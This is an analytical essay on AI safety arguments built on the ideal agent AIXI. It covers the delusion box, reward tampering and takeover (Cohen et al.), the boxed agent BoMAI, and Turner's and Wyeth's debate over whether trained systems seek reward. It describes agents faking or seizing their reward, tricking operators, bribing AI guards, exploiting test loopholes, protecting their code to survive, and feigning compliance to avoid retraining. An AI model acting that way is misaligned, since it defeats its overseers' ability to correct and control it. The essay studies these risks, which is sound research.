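In his 2012 survey, Hutter guessed how a robot with AIXI for a brain would behave. Many arguments about AI safety start with the same kind of reasoning. Someone works out what an ideal agent would do in some situation, then infers that sufficiently capable real systems would do the same. According to one well-known argument, a reward-maximising agent will take control of whatever delivers the reward, then stop people from taking it back. The reasoning about the ideal agent is fairly secure, and critics mostly attack the inference to real systems, because a system trained with rewards may end up pursuing something other than reward.

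### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent modelled on AIXI would do if it could alter its own inputs. They imagined a device, the delusion box, placed between the agent and the world. In each round, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. The box applies this program to the world's output and passes the result to the agent. A real counterpart would be a robot that can reprogram the hardware that measures its reward.

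The argument has three premises:

1. The agent maximises expected reward, and the reward is part of what it observes.
2. The box can replace any reward with 1, the maximum.
3. The agent has explored enough to give the box's existence a high probability, P.

Suppose that the agent expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it uses the box, it expects at least P, because the box delivers 1 whenever it exists. If it doesn't, it expects at most P · r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

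P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 honestly will do so by the time it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Shows itself a reward of 1 in every round |
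| Goal-seeking | Observing as soon as possible that it has reached a goal | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Avoids constant use, because its own program cannot teach it about the world |

The goal-seeking agent needs very little confidence in the box to use it. Its formula halves the value of success for every step of delay. If three faked observations would count as success and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once its confidence P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128.

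Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that fakes its reward may not be harmless, because it still has a reason to protect its code. They let the environment overwrite the agent's code, and consider a simple case where the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0. The agent can still see what is happening in the world while it fakes its reward. Its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The argument is informal and assumes the agent already knows its environment, but they expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

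Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, responds that designers can define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the environment instead of its observations. An agent that wants its owner to be healthy then gains nothing from a false reading, because its model still represents the owner as ill. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like those of a person who may shoot themselves because they mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

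Dropping the reward signal doesn't by itself keep an agent from using the box. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of goals by letting the agent assign a value to each possible history of interaction. The goal-seeking agent in the table also values histories, and it uses the box because the box lets it fake them.

### Rewards as messages

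The delusion box argument assumes that the agent already knows it can alter its reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts with an agent that still has to find out where its reward comes from. Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

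In one thought experiment, a magic box has a screen that shows how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the screen, and a computer reads the number and gives it to an agent as its reward. Every reward so far fits both the distal hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the screen, and the proximal hypothesis, that it is the number the camera sees. An agent that believes the distal hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal hypothesis will try to control what the camera sees.

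The argument makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent and its situation:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming preference for the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
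5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. The agent can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs a test, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. Under assumptions 5 and 6, the agent can then secure the camera against anyone who might interfere. It always has a use for more energy and better defences, because even raising its chance of full reward forever from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is an improvement. People need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

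Assumptions 3 and 4 are matters of degree. Suppose the agent has 1,000 rounds left and improving the world earns it 0.6 per round. Controlling the camera earns it 1 per round if the proximal hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. Testing which hypothesis is true means giving up one round's reward. If the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely, testing first earns an expected 999 × 0.8, or about 799, compared with 600 for improving the world without testing. Testing lowers the expected reward if the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability below about 0.15%. With only three rounds left, testing lowers it even at equal odds.

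Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that assumption 3 probably fails for a chess program, because "winning gives reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one in which a computer on Earth simulates chess and could be made to record a false win. A program that plans rationally would spend no time on the more complicated hypothesis. Assumption 4 can fail for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards.

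Trainers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the screen themselves and pressing a button to mark the reward as invalid. A slightly modified proximal hypothesis still fits this evidence: the reward is the number the camera records, except when somebody presses the button. Exceptions like this make the hypothesis more complex, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough of them could make the agent dismiss it.

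He is less hopeful about using other AI systems as guards. If the guards also maximise reward, a stronger agent can offer them full reward forever in return for not interfering, and they have no reason to refuse. This argument depends on the guards meeting the same assumptions as the agent, so it doesn't apply to guards that pursue a goal other than reward.

### A design that removes the incentive

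Researchers have also used ideal agents to look for safer designs. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for any rounds left.

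BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. By the time its actions could affect the outside world, it has already received all of that reward, so it gains nothing from power over that world. The sealed room is meant to make assumption 5 of the 2022 argument false.

BoMAI plans using its single most probable hypothesis. Like the later agent Mentee, it leaves exploration to a human mentor, relies on the mentor less over time, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. This reward guarantee requires BoMAI's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's policy. BoMAI hands control to the mentor for a whole episode at a time.

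Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in the simple version of this design. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and BoMAI might form the hypothesis that its reward is whatever that cell ends up containing. It could then trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that leads someone to change the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience cannot refute this hypothesis. This is the same problem as with the camera, because the message has always agreed with the thing it reports.

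Cohen and colleagues' solution is to change BoMAI's prior. Each hypothesis gets a limited amount of memory for calculating what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. A harmful hypothesis, in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards, has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a hypothesis's weight by β, a number below 1. With β = 0.1, twenty extra cells divide the weight by 10^20. They prove that as β approaches zero, so does the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to harmful hypotheses.

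The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better-performing programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the assumption about harmful hypotheses. The proof also sets no limit on how long its guarantee takes to apply, so it doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour early on. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer.

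BoMAI may also give convincing answers instead of correct ones, because the operator rewards whatever seems right. Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable because people can keep adjusting a system whose failures are not catastrophic.

### Why study an agent nobody can build?

Ring and Orseau defend their choice of an uncomputable agent by arguing that only such agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy. That makes them useful for studying the limits of computable agents. If an agent with unlimited computation tampers with its reward, more computation will not fix the problem. AIXI could realise that nobody wanted it to tamper and do so anyway, because its goal is the reward. Making a system smart enough to understand what its developers wanted therefore may not prevent tampering.

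The argument does not show that weaker systems have the same problem. A weaker system may never discover that it can tamper, or may be unable to do so without being detected. Weaker systems can also be dangerous in ways that an ideal agent is not, for example by making a serious mistake because they had no time to compute a better action.

Ideal agents also have the advantage of precision. Cohen and colleagues argue that "future AI" is too informal a concept to analyse until somebody replaces it with a well-defined algorithm. Their own work supports this. In a cause-and-effect diagram of the sealed room, BoMAI appeared to have no reason to influence the outside world. They found the problem with the memory cell only when they considered exactly which hypotheses BoMAI could believe.

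Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, adds that the theory describes AI systems at a useful level of detail, as systems that pursue a goal using a learned predictive model whose workings are mostly hidden. Pretrained language models match the predictive part well, because they give explicit probabilities for the next word but researchers understand little of what happens inside them. The match is worse after training with rewards, which produces behaviour without any explicit planning for developers to inspect. Wyeth concedes that the theory may therefore overestimate how much access developers have.

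### Trained by reward, but not for reward

The researcher Alex Turner denies that training with rewards generally produces a system that pursues reward. Hear This Idea illustrates his objection with dog breeding. If a breeder picks the puppy that is best at some task out of ten in each generation, the dogs may become very good at the task without knowing that anyone was selecting them.

Turner gives the example of an AI that people reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Common training methods use the reward to adjust the network, making whatever led to the reward more likely. The network was probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the adjustment strengthens habits related to them. Suppose the AI later learns that a button triggers the reward. Pressing it would not put any rubbish in the bin and would train the AI to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish,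 so an AI that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press it.

Turner rejects the premise that the system chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. Ring and Orseau make this premise part of their agent's definition. The 2022 argument also depends on it, because an agent that can work out where its reward comes from won't necessarily try to get more reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward and kill people in the process, but he sees no reason to think training makes real systems more like AIXI.

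One reply is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should favour those that seek it. Turner answers that training equally favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always the only red object, then seeking reward, seeking exits and seeking red objects all work equally well. He also rejects arguments based on theorems that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. The theorems require the agent to try every action, and an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

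Cohen replies, in the same interview, that fixed habits won't be enough for an agent that has to keep learning new tasks. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, for example, has to work out what counts as success in each. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. If someone says that a system simply wants to win at chess, he would call it a reward maximiser with an extremely strong initial belief that reward comes from winning.

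This reply shows that a versatile agent needs feedback, but not that the agent ultimately wants feedback. A monk may know that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. A player can use the score to learn the rules of a game without wanting to gain points by cheating.

Cohen's case is stronger for systems that learn many unrelated tasks, because reward may be the only thing those tasks have in common. Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks could strengthen reasoning about reward. In 2022 he saw no reason why a system would think about reward early in training, but he now acknowledges that a pretrained language model could do so from the start, and that training with rewards might reinforce those thoughts. He considers this an empirical question.

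### Fixed goals and consistent preferences

Another objection is that AIXI keeps its goal separate from everything it learns. Its predictions change with experience, but it always maximises the sum of its rewards. Safety arguments often extend this picture to an agent with a fixed goal about the world, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and a planner that serves this goal. Such an agent needs a function that can score any future the planner generates, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one.

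If a paperclip-making agent's utility function scores its observations, the agent will keep looking at the paperclips it already has, because looking away to make more would lower its score. A new camera could also make the scores meaningless. If the function instead scores the agent's model of the world, as Hibbard proposes, the programmers have to know in advance how a system much more intelligent than they are will represent paperclips. The function may also stop working when the agent revises its concepts. Chess programs avoid these difficulties because their programmers know the rules and can define a win exactly.

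Some safety arguments that start from ideal agents assume that an advanced agent has a fixed goal that still gives sensible scores however widely the planner searches. One objection is that advanced systems will probably have to learn their goals from examples. A learned goal might not stay fixed, because developers could correct it with more data and it could drift as the system has new experiences. It would also contain errors, and a planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find plans that exploit them. The system might then behave erratically instead of competently pursuing a strange goal.

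The objection is much stronger against the paperclip maximiser than against the arguments about reward. AIXI predicts the rewards it will receive and adds them up, so nobody has to write a function that recognises paperclips. But relying on observed reward also gives it a reason to use the delusion box. A system with a learned goal can have a similar weakness, because a plan that exploits errors in its scoring function can score as high as a plan that succeeds.

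Another reason some people expect advanced systems to resemble ideal agents is that inconsistent preferences can be expensive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. After three swaps, it has its original item back and is three cents poorer. A trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left, so agents seem to face strong pressure to be consistent.

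The example leaves out the enormous amount of computation an agent would need to check its preferences for consistency across every situation it might face. Finding a profitable series of trades against a complicated agent is also difficult. The agent could also stop trading with anyone it keeps losing to, and if it stopped after ten losses, it would be ten cents poorer. The safety argument assumes that the pressure to remove inconsistencies is strong enough to turn a capable system into a maximiser of one fixed quantity. The theorems about exploitation do not establish this, because they do not cover how often anyone will find and use the opportunities.

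### Wyeth's replies

Cole Wyeth once offered rebuttals to nearly every criticism of AIXI, but later said he had considerably overstated his case. He now considers many of them roughly correct but not formal enough. He wants researchers to work out mathematically where AIXI fails as a model, because the details could show when the same difficulties will arise in real systems.

In response to Turner's objection, Wyeth accepts that current models do not receive rewards while they work. He expects this to change as companies give models tasks that last for weeks and train them continually. A model might then be updated many times during a single task, and developers might also show the model its rewards to help steer it. He thinks such a model would have an optimisation target much like AIXI's, but might still not pursue it.

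A commenter on Wyeth's post objects that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its training rewards. AIXI's designer writes its goal into its definition, so the problem cannot arise in the same form. Wyeth replies that something similar can happen, because AIXI has to learn what produces its rewards and a bad prior can leave it permanently convinced of a false explanation. Its behaviour might then look as if it had learned the wrong goal.

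He also describes three ways in which a trained system might fail to pursue reward:

- The reward process changes after training, so the goal that the system learned no longer makes sense.
- The system becomes much more capable, reconsiders its situation and stops caring about reward. It may keep collecting reward for a while so that nobody changes it.
- The system never cared about reward, only about something that happened to go along with it until circumstances changed.

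Wyeth worries about all three to some degree, but discussions with Cohen have made him less worried about the last two. Training rewards a system across a very wide range of tasks and conditions, so a system that generalises well should generalise towards something like AIXI. He sees no reason why a change as trivial as a new year would disrupt the system's goals but not its abilities.

One answer is that broad training is better evidence that a system's abilities will generalise than that its goal will. A system with a false belief about the world will tend to fail at what it is trying to do, which gives it evidence of the mistake and a reason to correct it. But if a system has learned an unintended goal, it may succeed at everything it tries and so have no reason, by its own standards, to change the goal.

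The claim that training leads towards AIXI also needs more support. *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026) motivates a new safety laboratory with the belief that reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. But it also says that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that it is uncertain what path the agents will take and how closely they will converge.

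### Recognising a system that seeks reward

Turner suggests that experimenters could classify a system as seeking reward if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Gaming a score is not enough to meet this criterion. In one well-known example, an AI-controlled boat in a racing game collected items instead of finishing the race. This showed that the designers had rewarded the wrong thing, but not what the AI would have done if it could have changed the score directly.

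If developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent might learn the goal of writing a working program, making the tests pass, or getting the reward itself. These goals would lead to different behaviour in some situations.

| Situation | Wants a working program | Wants the tests to pass | Wants the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests have a loophole that saves work | Writes a working program | Uses the loophole | Uses the loophole |
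| The agent can edit the reward record directly | Leaves the record alone | Leaves the record alone | Edits the record |
| The agent knows that this task carries no reward | Writes a working program | Uses the loophole | Has no reason to do either |

An experiment with a loophole can therefore show that the agent does not simply want a working program, but not which of the other two goals it has. The remaining situations are more informative, provided the agent believes what the experimenters tell it.

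Even an agent that edits its reward record may not want reward for its own sake. An agent with another long-term goal might take control of the reward process to prevent its developers from training that goal away. Experimenters could look at what the agent does next, because one that wants reward should set the record to the maximum, while one that wants to protect its goal might prefer to stop the training. An agent might also collect reward during training only to avoid being changed, in which case it would look like a reward seeker until it had a chance to act on its real goal. A language model might also imitate a reward-seeking AI it has read about.

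These possibilities strengthen part of the 2022 conclusion, because advanced agents might interfere with their rewards whether or not Turner is right about what they want. But a safety measure that works for one kind of agent may not work for another. BoMAI is harmless because it cares only about the current episode's reward. An agent in the same room that cared about the outside world would have a reason to manipulate the operator before the door opened.

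### Testing an argument against a real system

Another commenter on Wyeth's post suggests using AIXI as a baseline and asking when, and how closely, trained agents resemble it. Overall resemblance matters less than resemblance in the respects a particular argument depends on. An evaluator who applies an argument about an ideal agent to a real system should identify the argument's assumptions, check whether the system meets them, and work out whether the conclusion still holds if the system meets them only approximately.

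The main assumption in the delusion box argument is that the agent cares only about reward. Suppose that a real system instead gives a share w of its concern to completing the task, and that it can score 0.9 on both reward and the task by working honestly. If it uses the box, it gets a reward of 1 but does none of the task, so its total is 1 − w. It therefore uses the box if w is below 10%, which means the conclusion holds for small departures from pure reward-seeking but not for large ones. If the system could score 0.999 honestly, a w just over 0.1% would be enough to keep it from using the box. If it could use the box and still do the task equally well, it would use the box for any w below 100%.

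BoMAI's safety is much more sensitive to small violations. Suppose a system built to the same design gives a slight weight to the rewards of the next million episodes, and expects 0.5 in each. It discovers a plan that would raise each of them to 1 but sacrifice the current episode's reward, which is at most 1. The plan would add 500,000 in future rewards, so the system prefers the plan if it gives each future reward more than 1/500,000 of the weight of a present one. If the plan has only a 1% chance of success and gains nothing otherwise, the threshold rises to 1/5,000. A developer would have to show that training had removed practically all concern for later episodes, and good behaviour within single episodes would not show this.

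The test can also show that an argument applies only to the ideal it came from. Some researchers worry that Solomonoff induction has a "malign prior", because a short program can simulate an entire universe, and intelligent beings in that universe might try to manipulate anyone who uses the universal prior to make predictions. This worry depends on a prior that ignores how long programs take to run. Under the speed prior that Filan and colleagues introduced, a program that needs 2^200 steps before such beings appear loses as much weight as if it were 200 bits longer. Real predictors could not run such a program. They might still reason about such beings without simulating them, but that concern needs a separate argument that real predictors would do so and would change their predictions as a result.
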